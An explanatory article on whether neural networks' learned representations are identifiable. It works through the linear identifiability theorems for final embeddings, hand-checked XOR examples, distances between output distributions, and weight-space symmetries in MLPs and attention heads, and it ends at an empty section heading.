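# Identifiable output representations and unconstrained hidden layers in neural networks

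## What does it mean to say that a network's representation is unique?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through a series of intermediate steps. Each step produces a list of numbers, called the network's representation of the input at that step. In statistics, a quantity inside a model is identifiable if the observable data determine its value. For neural networks, the question is whether two networks that make the same predictions must also have the same representations. Theorems show that, with some qualifications, this is true of the last representation before the output. They do not cover earlier representations, although these are often similar across separately trained networks too.

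### Layers, embeddings and seeds

In the simplest networks, each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One such sum with its nonlinearity is a unit, or neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. Hidden layers are the ones between input and output. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (Freedman, 2019) works this out with small matrices.

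Many networks choose among a fixed set of outputs. An image classifier chooses among classes, and a language model chooses the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The last hidden layer of such a network holds a vector $f(x)$, the final embedding of the input $x$. Each possible output $y$ has a vector of its own, $u(y)$, its unembedding. The inner product of the two is a score called the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

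$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{u(y)\cdot f(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{u(y')\cdot f(x)}}$$

Suppose the final embedding is (1, 2) and the three possible next words have unembeddings (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An earlier layer is any hidden layer before the final embedding.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention blocks and MLP blocks read this vector and add their outputs to it. Attention blocks move information between token positions, while MLP blocks are small layered networks applied to each position separately. The residual stream after any layer therefore equals the input's initial embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

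Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower a loss, a number measuring how badly the predictions fit the data. The seed is the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed gives a second network trained in the same way. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a small network from 50 seeds to combine permutations of five objects. The runs consistently memorised their training examples early and only much later began to get unseen ones right. This similar behaviour leaves open how much the networks have in common internally.

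### Function, weights, activations, mechanism

Two networks can be "the same" in several senses. In the loosest sense, they compute the same function from inputs to outputs. Two models are distribution-equivalent if they assign the same probability to every output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Even perfect agreement on a dataset is therefore a much weaker condition.

A network's weights are hardly ever unique. If two units in a hidden layer are swapped along with their connections, the network still computes the same function. A layer of a thousand units has 1000! such orderings, and reordering is only one of the weight-space symmetries, the changes to the weights that don't change the function. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, cite these symmetries as a reason identifiability research on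 neural networks turned from parameters to representations.

The activations at a layer form a map from inputs to vectors, and a theorem about "the representation" is about this map. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, compared networks by their similarity matrices, which list the inner product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. They give examples of networks that compute the same function but have nearly uncorrelated matrices, and of networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated ones. Their networks have a single hidden layer, and those that compute the same function have more units than it needs, so the examples show that such mismatches are possible but not how often they occur in large trained models.

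The last item is the mechanism, the sequence of internal steps by which a network computes its output. Interpretability researchers usually describe a mechanism using a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of some of its components or features and the connections that carry information between them. Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how finely one describes them, so a claim of sameness needs a stated level of detail. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) distinguishes the coarser questions from that of mechanistic interpretability, which is whether a network's input-output behaviour is also implemented in the same way.

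### Unique up to what?

Hidden vectors from two networks almost never match number for number, since even swapping two units breaks the match. Uniqueness is therefore defined relative to a class $\mathcal{H}$ of allowed maps from the representation space to itself, and a smaller class makes a stronger claim. A representation is identifiable up to $\mathcal{H}$ if, whenever two models with representations $f$ and $f'$ have the same observable behavior, some map $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies $f(x) = h(f'(x))$ for every input $x$.

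A permutation reorders a vector's coordinates, so (3, 4) becomes (4, 3). If two networks match up to permutation, each neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other, and a finding about neuron 7 applies to its counterpart once that neuron has been identified. A rotation by a quarter turn changes (3, 4) to (−4, 3). If two networks match only up to rotation, single neurons need not have exact counterparts, but the rotation preserves the vector's length of 5 and all distances and angles between the representations of inputs. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear, so it need not preserve distances. For example, doubling the first coordinate changes (3, 4) to (6, 4), whose length is about 7.2. Any value that can be computed as a weighted sum of the coordinates can still be computed after the map, using different weights.

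Some of this freedom is unavoidable at the final embedding. Doubling every final embedding and halving every unembedding leaves the logits unchanged. So does multiplying every final embedding $f$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and every unembedding $u$ by $M^{-\top}$, because $(M^{-\top}u)\cdot(Mf) = u\cdot f$. Output probabilities can therefore determine the final embedding only up to an invertible linear map, at best. The output-layer theorems prove that they do so under a diversity condition, which requires the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings to span the whole space.

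In real models the match is approximate, so Nelson and colleagues' definition allows an error of at most $\epsilon$ after applying the best map in the class. For two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they measured an average error of 0.219 of the representation's diameter with the best permutation, 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map.

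The natural class of maps to allow between representations depends on where they are in the network. In the hidden layer of an MLP block, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are meaningful. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, and that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the computation, provided the blocks that read and write it are changed to match. (They leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates this slightly.) *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, finds that networks trained from two seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, but different features if no rotation is allowed. A report that two models "learned different features" is therefore incomplete unless it names the class of maps.

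Nelson and colleagues distinguish two senses of "identifiable". Statistical identifiability means that any two networks that minimise the expected loss have representations that match up to $\mathcal{H}$ and an error $\epsilon$. Structural identifiability assumes that hidden factors $u$ generated the data, and requires every trained network's representation to match $u$, again up to $\mathcal{H}$ and $\epsilon$.

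In images of a white square at varying horizontal positions, the hidden factor $u$ is the position. A network has recovered $u$ if its representation tracks the position, perhaps with left and right reversed, since the images don't determine which way the coordinate should run. If every run recovers $u$, the runs also agree with one another. But runs can agree without recovering the hidden factors, because they could all learn the same scrambled mixture. Photographs of cells, for example, vary with the biology and also with the microscope and the batch, and a representation could blend these in the same way on every run. Showing that networks converge on each other therefore doesn't show that they converge on the structure of the world.

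The corresponding term for mechanisms is universality, the hypothesis that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, from a weak form. In the weak form, common principles give rise to a shared family of features and circuits, but which of them a given model learns is somewhat arbitrary. They judged the evidence from their group-theory tasks to be compelling for the weak form and against the strong one.

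The terms "weak" and "strong" universality are not quite settled. Barez and colleagues use "weak" for convergence in algorithms and "strong" for convergence in internal representations, so a high similarity score between two networks' activations counts towards strong universality. It would not be enough under the definition Chughtai and colleagues use, because the circuits have to match as well.

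### Two networks for XOR

Two networks small enough to check by hand show how much earlier layers can differ. Their task is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR is the standard small example of a task that needs a hidden layer. A linear formula $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3$ would need $w_3 = 0$ to output 0 on 00, and then $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ to output 1 on 10 and 01. With those weights it outputs 2 on 11, where the correct answer is 0.

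Two hidden ReLU units are enough. Network A computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and Network B computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Both networks pass the result through one more ReLU, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Each network then has a hidden layer of two numbers followed by a layer of one number, which is the final embedding.

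| Input | A: two-unit layer | B: two-unit layer | A: one-number layer | B: one-number layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical, so with the same unembeddings the two networks assign the same probabilities on all four inputs. Their two-unit hidden layers differ. Network A in effect counts the ones and then corrects when there are two, so its hidden layer merges 01 and 10 into one representation. Network B compares the inputs in each direction and merges 00 and 11.

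No function, linear or not, maps either network's two-unit layer to the other's. A map from A's layer to B's would have to send (1, 0) to both (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a map back would have to send (0, 0) to both (0, 0) and (2, 1). Each layer gives the same vector to some inputs that get different vectors in the other. By the definition above, the two-unit layer is not identifiable up to any class of maps, while the one-number layer right after it is the same in both networks and needs no map.

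Networks like A and B also arise from gradient descent, the ordinary training method. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, in two families that solve the task with different functions. The similarity matrices of solutions from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated. In four of the six solutions the hidden units have parallel incoming weights, as in Network A, and in the other two the incoming weights point in opposite directions, as in Network B.

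Networks A and B agree on the four training points but are not equivalent, since they differ between those points. At the input (0.5, 0.5), Network A gives 1 and Network B gives 0. Freedman places both in a continuous family of functions that all pass through the four XOR points. If we read the inputs as the probabilities that two statements are true, the family covers different assumptions about how the statements are related. For example, the probability that two fair coins differ is 0 if they always land alike (Network B), 1 if they always land opposite ways (Network A), and 0.5 if they are independent. The training points fit all of these assumptions, so they don't determine which is right.

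Requiring networks to agree on every input closes that gap, but it does not make the hidden layer unique. We can add a third hidden unit, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$, to Network B and set its outgoing weight to zero. The network still computes the same function on the whole plane. But its hidden layer now sends 00 to (0, 0, 0) and 11 to (0, 0, 2), while the original layer sent both inputs to the same point. Dropping the third coordinate maps the wider layer to the original one, but no function maps the original layer to the wider one.

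Two networks can make the same predictions on every possible input and still differ greatly in their earlier layers. Trained networks seem to differ less than they could. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects observations of similar internal representations across random initialisations, widths and architectures, and even between networks trained on different datasets. Matching predictions determine only the final embedding, so they don't explain why the earlier layers are so often similar too.

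## What do the output-layer theorems prove?

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved the basic theorem for a large family of models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Under the diversity condition, distribution-equivalent models have final embeddings that are equal up to an invertible linear map. The proof requires little more than taking logarithms and inverting one matrix.

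### The proof

The family contains every model in which $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{u(y)\cdot f(x)}$. This includes classifiers that end in a softmax and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. It also includes contrastive models, which learn to pick the true match for an input from a set of candidates. In these models, a second network can compute each candidate's vector $u(y)$. Models that add a constant, called a bias, to each logit also fit this form if we append a 1 to every final embedding and the bias to the matching unembedding.

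Take two models, one with embeddings $f$ and unembeddings $u$, the other with $f'$ and $u'$. Both have final embeddings of $M$ numbers, and both give the same probabilities. Now pick any two outputs $a$ and $b$ and divide their probabilities:

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \frac{e^{u(a)\cdot f(x)}}{e^{u(b)\cdot f(x)}}$$

The division cancels the denominator of the softmax, because $a$ and $b$ share it. The two models agree on every probability, so they also agree on this ratio. Taking logarithms of both models' ratios gives

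$$(u(a) - u(b))\cdot f(x) = (u'(a) - u'(b))\cdot f'(x).$$

This is one linear equation connecting the two final embeddings. One equation can't determine the $M$ numbers in $f'(x)$, so we choose $M$ pairs of outputs and write down the equation for each. Let $L$ be the matrix whose columns are the first model's $M$ difference vectors, and $L'$ the matrix of the second model's differences for the same pairs. The $M$ equations together are

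$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x).$$

If both matrices are invertible, we can solve for the second model's embedding:

$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ is invertible and contains only unembeddings, so it is the same for every input. That completes the proof. (The paper's last line drops a transpose from $A$, which doesn't affect the result.)

We can try this on the three-word example from earlier, where the unembeddings were (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) and the final embedding was (1, 2). The log-ratios of the first and second words' probabilities to the third's are 2 and 1. Suppose a second model has unembeddings (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 0) and gives the same probabilities. Its final embedding $(s, t)$ must satisfy $s + t = 2$ and $2s = 1$, so it is (0.5, 1.5). On another input, where the first model has the embedding (4, 1), the second must have (2, −1). In both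 cases, multiplying the first model's vector by the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1) gives the second model's vector.

A similar argument shows that if the final embeddings span the whole space, the differences between unembeddings must satisfy $u'(a) - u'(b) = A^{-\top}(u(a) - u(b))$. The probabilities constrain only these differences, because adding the same vector to every unembedding shifts all the logits for an input by the same amount, which the softmax cancels.

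### The diversity condition

For a final embedding of $M$ numbers, the proof needs $M$ pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. With $K$ outputs, every difference is a combination of the $K - 1$ differences from one fixed output, so at most $K - 1$ of them can be independent. The condition therefore requires at least $M + 1$ outputs.

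Roeder and colleagues consider this requirement mild when there are enough outputs, because randomly initialised unembeddings then meet it with probability one. Language models have plenty of outputs. The smallest GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has a 768-number final embedding. Image classifiers often have too few. One with ten classes and a 512-number final embedding has at most nine independent unembedding differences, so the theorem does not apply to it.

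The one-number last layer of the XOR networks meets the condition. Here $M = 1$, so two outputs are enough. Any two unequal unembeddings have a non-zero difference, which is an invertible 1 × 1 matrix. The final embedding takes the value 1 on two of the inputs, which is enough to span a line. Any other network with a one-number final embedding and the same probabilities on the four inputs must therefore have 0 where these networks have 0, and the same non-zero constant wherever they have 1. (If the logits have biases, the 0 can shift as well.)

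Having enough outputs doesn't guarantee that their differences are independent. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two-dimensional final embeddings and three tokens, the minimum needed for the differences to span two dimensions. The unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so every difference points along the second axis. The first coordinate of the final embedding adds the same amount to all three logits and has no effect on the probabilities. Adding a cosine term to that coordinate gives a new model with exactly the same output distribution, but no linear map turns the old embeddings into the new ones.

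### Models that fail the condition

Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to models like this one. Their version also covers two models whose final embeddings differ in length, which the original theorem excludes. It compares only the part of each vector that affects the probabilities.

Let $u_0(y) = u(y) - u(y_0)$, where $y_0$ is a fixed reference output. The probabilities depend only on the inner products $f(x)\cdot u_0(y)$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the span of the final embeddings and $\mathcal{G}$ the span of the differences $u_0(y)$. The diversity condition requires both $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ to be the whole representation space.

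In the paper's three-dimensional example, $\mathcal{F}$ contains the first and second axes and $\mathcal{G}$ contains the first and third. A final embedding then has the form $(a, b, 0)$ and a difference of unembeddings has the form $(c, 0, d)$. Their inner product is $ac$, so only the first axis affects the probabilities, and $b$ and $d$ could take any values without changing them.

In general, the part of the final embedding that matters is its projection onto a subspace $\mathcal{M}$, which we get by projecting $\mathcal{G}$ onto $\mathcal{F}$. For the unembeddings, the relevant subspace $\mathcal{N}$ is the projection of $\mathcal{F}$ onto $\mathcal{G}$. In the example, both are the first axis. If $P_{\mathcal{M}}$ and $P_{\mathcal{N}}$ are the projections onto these subspaces, then

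$$f(x)\cdot u_0(y) = P_{\mathcal{M}}f(x)\cdot P_{\mathcal{N}}u_0(y).$$

The two subspaces always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. The example model has an effective complexity of 1, although its vectors have three numbers.

The effective complexity is also the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of a table with a row for every input and a column for every output. Each entry is the log-ratio of that output's probability to the reference output's, given that input. Models with the same output distribution have the same table, so they have the same effective complexity. Therefore, if two such models both have embeddings of length $M$, checking the diversity condition on one of them is enough. If that model satisfies it, the table has rank $M$, and the other model's vectors must also span all $M$ dimensions.

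Two models, the second marked with tildes, are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and their relevant parts match up to linear maps:

$$P_{\mathcal{M}}f(x) = \mathbf{M}\,P_{\tilde{\mathcal{M}}}\tilde f(x), \qquad P_{\mathcal{N}}u_0(y) = \mathbf{N}\,P_{\tilde{\mathcal{N}}}\tilde u_0(y).$$

The matrices $\mathbf{M}$ and $\mathbf{N}$ must be invertible as maps between these subspaces and satisfy $\mathbf{M}^\top\mathbf{N} = P_{\tilde{\mathcal{M}}}P_{\tilde{\mathcal{N}}}$, which keeps the inner products equal. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same output distribution exactly when they are equivalent in this sense. This equivalence therefore covers every way the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings can vary without changing the probabilities.

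For instance, one model could have final embeddings on a curved surface in three dimensions, while its unembedding differences all lie in a plane. A second model with two-dimensional embeddings can have the same output distribution. If we project the first model's embeddings onto the plane, a linear map matches them to the second model's embeddings. The height of the surface above the plane is arbitrary. The theorem requires both models to use the same set of tokens, so it doesn't directly compare language models with different vocabularies.

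### Linear properties hold in all equivalent models or in none

Researchers have found many linear patterns in the representations of language models. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" tends to be parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues ask whether a pattern like this, if one model has it, must appear in every model with the same output distribution.

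Their main case is a property called relational linearity. Take a text $s$ and append a query $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the query linearly if some fixed matrix $A_q$ and vector $a_q$ satisfy

$$f(s + q) = A_q f(s) + a_q$$

for every text $s$, where $s + q$ means the text followed by the query. (The full definition only requires this within a chosen subspace, such as the one containing the difference between "yes" and "no".) Suppose one model has this property and the diversity condition holds. An equivalent model has embeddings $f' = Bf$ for some invertible $B$, and substituting gives

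$$f'(s + q) = BA_qB^{-1}f'(s) + Ba_q.$$

This is again a fixed matrix times the old embedding, plus a fixed vector, so the second model has the property too. The same argument works in the other direction, so either all of the equivalent models represent the query linearly or none do. If the diversity condition fails, the result still holds for linear properties that involve only the subspaces $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{N}$.

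The result extends to linear probing, in which a linear classifier predicts the answer to a query from the embedding of the text without the query appended. It does not extend to every geometric property. For example, the cosine similarity of two final embeddings can differ between equivalent models.

The unembedding differences for "easy"/"easiest" and "lucky"/"luckiest" are parallel within $\mathcal{N}$ exactly when the log-ratio of "easy" to "easiest" is a constant multiple of the log-ratio of "lucky" to "luckiest" across all contexts. This condition depends only on the output probabilities, so equivalent models share it. Outside $\mathcal{N}$, the differences can point in any direction.

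Yet researchers see parallel lines when they plot the raw vectors. These plots usually use principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the parts of the vectors that don't affect the output were large, they would dominate the plots and hide the parallel lines. Marconato and colleagues infer that these parts are small in the models people train. The general theorem doesn't explain why. The diversity condition may hold, in which case no such parts exist, or the architecture or training algorithm may keep them small.

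### The proofs do not refer to layers

The proofs use only the vectors $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$, not how a network computes them. Marconato and colleagues treat $f$ as an arbitrary function, so the proofs would still hold if we replaced a transformer with a lookup table that lists the final embedding of every input.

The theorem therefore applies whether the two networks share an architecture or one has 2 layers and the other has 100. In both cases it matches their final embeddings. None of its equations includes an earlier layer, so it is compatible with pairs like the XOR networks, whose two-unit hidden layers are not related by any function.

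*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues) describes the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem. Some later work derives constraints on earlier layers, but only by adding assumptions about the rest of the network.

### How well does the theorem describe trained networks?

The theorem also assumes that the two models' probabilities are exactly equal. Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi point out in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity through Identifiability* that this is rarely true of models trained from different initial weights. Perfect training would make the probabilities equal if both models could match the data distribution exactly, but language models of this form can't, because a softmax gives some probability even to the many token sequences that never occur in real text. The limited number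 of dimensions in the final embedding can also prevent an exact match.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained models follow the theorem anyway. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly with each other. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the sets and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

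In the first test, small networks sorted points in the plane into 18 classes, using a final embedding of two numbers. A network of the same design had generated the labels, so a perfect fit was possible. The average correlation between two training runs rose to its maximum after about 4,000 steps. A second test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each network received a patch from the top half of a photograph and had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half. The networks' final embeddings became more linearly similar with longer training, more data and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

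The third test compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. For every pair of models, Roeder and colleagues correlated the last hidden layer and three earlier layers, after reducing each layer to its directions of greatest variance. The last layer was much more similar across models than the earlier ones. One would expect this if training pushed the models towards the same output distribution, but it supports the theorem only loosely. The models have embeddings of different lengths, which the original theorem excludes, and their output probabilities differ from one another. The theorem also puts no requirement on earlier layers, so it doesn't predict that they will be less similar.

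### Nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Whether models with nearly equal probabilities have nearly matching embeddings depends on how we measure the difference between the probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(p/p')$ over the outputs, weighted by their probability under $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee nearly matching embeddings. For any positive threshold, however small, there are two models whose divergence is below it but whose final embeddings are far from matching under any linear map.

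A four-class version of their construction is easy to check. One classifier maps pictures of cats to (1, 0), dogs to (0, 1), ships to (−1, 0) and trucks to (0, −1). Each class's unembedding points in the same direction as its pictures and has length $\rho$. A second classifier is the same except that it swaps the positions of dogs and ships, for both pictures and unembeddings.

No linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second's. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but the embeddings of cats and ships are opposite in the first model and at right angles in the second.

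Both classifiers give the correct class the same probability on every picture and differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong classes. For a picture of a cat, the least likely class is ship under the first classifier and dog under the second. As $\rho$ grows, the correct class takes nearly all the probability, so this difference contributes little to the KL divergence. The divergence falls from about 0.13 at $\rho = 3$ to about 0.0005 at $\rho = 10$, although the embeddings stay the same.

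This is consistent with the exact theorem. The proof uses the log-ratios of all the outputs, including very unlikely ones, whereas the KL divergence weights each output by its probability. If one model gives an output a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. But it changes the output's log-ratio by about 6.9, and the proof doesn't weight that change by probability.

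The same problem affects the training loss. If each input in a dataset has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have very different embeddings, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, not on how each model divides the small remaining probability among the other labels.

### A distance that does give a guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues propose another way to compare the models, the log-likelihood variance distance, which doesn't discount unlikely outputs. For each output, take the log-probabilities that a model gives it across the inputs. Divide them by the standard deviation of that output's log-ratio to a reference output. Then subtract one model's rescaled values from the other's and measure how much the difference varies across inputs. Repeat this with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged. The distance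 is the largest variation found, measured as a standard deviation. (Two more terms, with very small weights in the experiments, compare the scaling factors themselves.)

If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$. Their measure of dissimilarity covers both embeddings and unembeddings, and it is 0 for models that the exact theorem would match. The bound is informative only when $2M\epsilon$ is below 1, which for a final embedding of 768 numbers requires a distance under about 0.00065. The guarantee also has technical conditions, including that the calculation must cover every class but one. Nielsen and colleagues expect that a tighter bound is possible and that a sufficiently varied subset of the classes would be enough.

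They also simulated two models built by their construction, keeping the embeddings fixed while making the unembeddings longer:

| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Log-likelihood variance distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence almost vanishes, while the new distance stays large and the embeddings stay almost completely uncorrelated.

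Swapped classes can also arise in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final embeddings so that they could plot them. Images of the same class formed clusters, and some clusters changed places between runs. In one run the trucks were between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they were between the automobiles and the horses. These two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their embeddings had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

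However, the KL divergence between these two classifiers was about 1.1, which is higher than any value in the table above. They perform equally well, but their output distributions are not close. The experiment shows that training can rearrange classes, but not that it does so when the KL divergence is tiny. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions may also make rearrangements more likely than a wider embedding would.

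In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from twenty seeds to classify points in the plane, with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. As width increased, the log-likelihood variance distance between models and the dissimilarity of their representations both fell, and both varied less from pair to pair. The two measures fell together even where the bound was too loose to guarantee this. On CIFAR-10, the models were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

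### How close are language models from different seeds?

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured this directly in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five training runs per size that differed only in the seed. They calculated the average KL divergence between the runs' next-token predictions over 4,662 tokens of text, at many points during training.

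The divergence between runs changed in four phases. For roughly the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly uniform predictions and their divergence hardly changed. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more similar as they learned how common each token is, while still mostly ignoring the context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context. After that, they slowly became more similar again, with larger models doing so faster.

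The smallest models barely recovered from the third phase and finished training about as far apart as they had started. That starting divergence need not be large, because untrained models all give roughly uniform predictions. The models' average error on the text fell throughout, even while the runs were moving apart, so each run was getting closer to the distribution of real text in a different way.

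The averages also hide large differences between tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the runs agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained models disagreed more than the untrained ones had.

Separately trained language models at these sizes therefore don't meet the theorem's premise, although the larger ones get closer to it. Even a low average divergence wouldn't be enough to apply the theorem approximately. In most contexts only a few next tokens are plausible, so nearly all of the vocabulary has negligible weight in the KL divergence. The log-ratios of the implausible tokens could differ a lot between two runs without raising the average much.

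## Which changes to the weights leave a network's function unchanged?

The output-layer theorems let the final embedding be any function of the input. A real network computes it with a particular architecture, and its weights determine every hidden layer, so comparing weights is another way to compare hidden layers. If two networks that compute the same function must also have the same weights, apart from some changes with known effects, then their hidden layers must match apart from those effects.

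The known changes that leave a network's function unchanged are its weight-space symmetries. A change $g$ to the weights $\theta$ is a symmetry if $f(g\cdot\theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$ for all weights and every input $x$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes these from looser symmetries that preserve only the loss, or only the outputs on a given batch of data.

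### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Consider a hidden layer $h = \sigma(W_1x + b_1)$ followed by $y = W_2h + b_2$, where $\sigma$ applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron. For any permutation matrix $P$, the change

$$W_1 \to PW_1,\qquad b_1 \to Pb_1,\qquad W_2 \to W_2P^{-1}$$

leaves $y$ the same and turns $h$ into $Ph$, which lists the same activations in a different order.

ReLU also allows rescaling, because $\mathrm{relu}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$. We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\lambda$. Its activation becomes $\lambda$ times as large, but the next layer receives the same input.

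A network with two hidden neurons shows both changes:

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$$

On the input (3, 1) its hidden vector is (3, 2) and its output is 12. Now scale the first neuron by 4 and swap the two:

$$y = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(4x_1 + 4x_2 - 4)$$

The hidden vector becomes (2, 12), and the output is still 12. On the input (1, 2), the hidden vector changes from (2, 0) to (0, 8) and the output stays at 4. Multiplying the old hidden vector by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (4, 0) gives the new one on every input.

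Mixing the two neurons would not preserve the network's function. Suppose the first neuron's input became the sum of the two neurons' original inputs. On the network input (3, 1), the original inputs are 3 and 2, and the ReLU of their sum equals the sum of their ReLUs. On (1, 2), they are 2 and −1, so the ReLU of their sum is 1 but the sum of their ReLUs is 2. A fixed change to the outgoing weights cannot correct an error that appears on only some network inputs.

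Other nonlinear functions have different symmetries. The function tanh satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so we can flip the sign of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron, but we can't rescale them. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that allows neither sign flips nor rescaling, so we can only reorder the neurons in their MLP blocks.

### Mixing inside attention heads

An attention block contains several heads. For each token, a head multiplies the (normalised) residual stream vector by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by a constant, gives a score. Softmax turns each token's scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these to take a weighted sum of the values. It then multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds it to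 the stream.

The queries and keys affect the output only through their inner products. For any invertible matrix $g$, the change

$$W_Q \to gW_Q,\qquad W_K \to g^{-\top}W_K$$

therefore preserves every score. This is the same trade that we can make between final embeddings and unembeddings. It mixes the coordinates of the queries and of the keys and leaves the attention weights alone. Nothing nonlinear acts on the coordinates of the values either, so the change

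$$W_V \to gW_V,\qquad W_O \to W_Og^{-1}$$

mixes the values and preserves the head's output. Zhao and colleagues add that the heads of a block can trade places if each keeps its four matrices.

In the smallest GPT-2, these symmetries give about 1.2 million independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function, equal to about 1% of the number of weights. The model has 144 attention heads with 64-number queries, keys and values, and each head allows two arbitrary invertible 64 × 64 matrices.

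Biases preserve all of these symmetries, as long as they change along with the weights, and they add a few more. Adding the same vector $c$ to every key changes all of a token's scores by the same amount, which softmax cancels. The key bias therefore shifts the keys but has no effect on the output. A bias on the values adds a constant vector to the head's output, so an output bias can replace it.

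Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, removes most of the query-key freedom. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The matrix $g$ then preserves the scores only if it commutes with all the rotations. If every pair has its own rate, $g$ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a 64-number query, this leaves $g$ with 64 degrees of freedom instead of 4,096. The bias on the keys also now affects the output, because its contribution to a score depends on position. The freedom in the values is unaffected, since this encoding doesn't rotate them.

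### Rotating the residual stream

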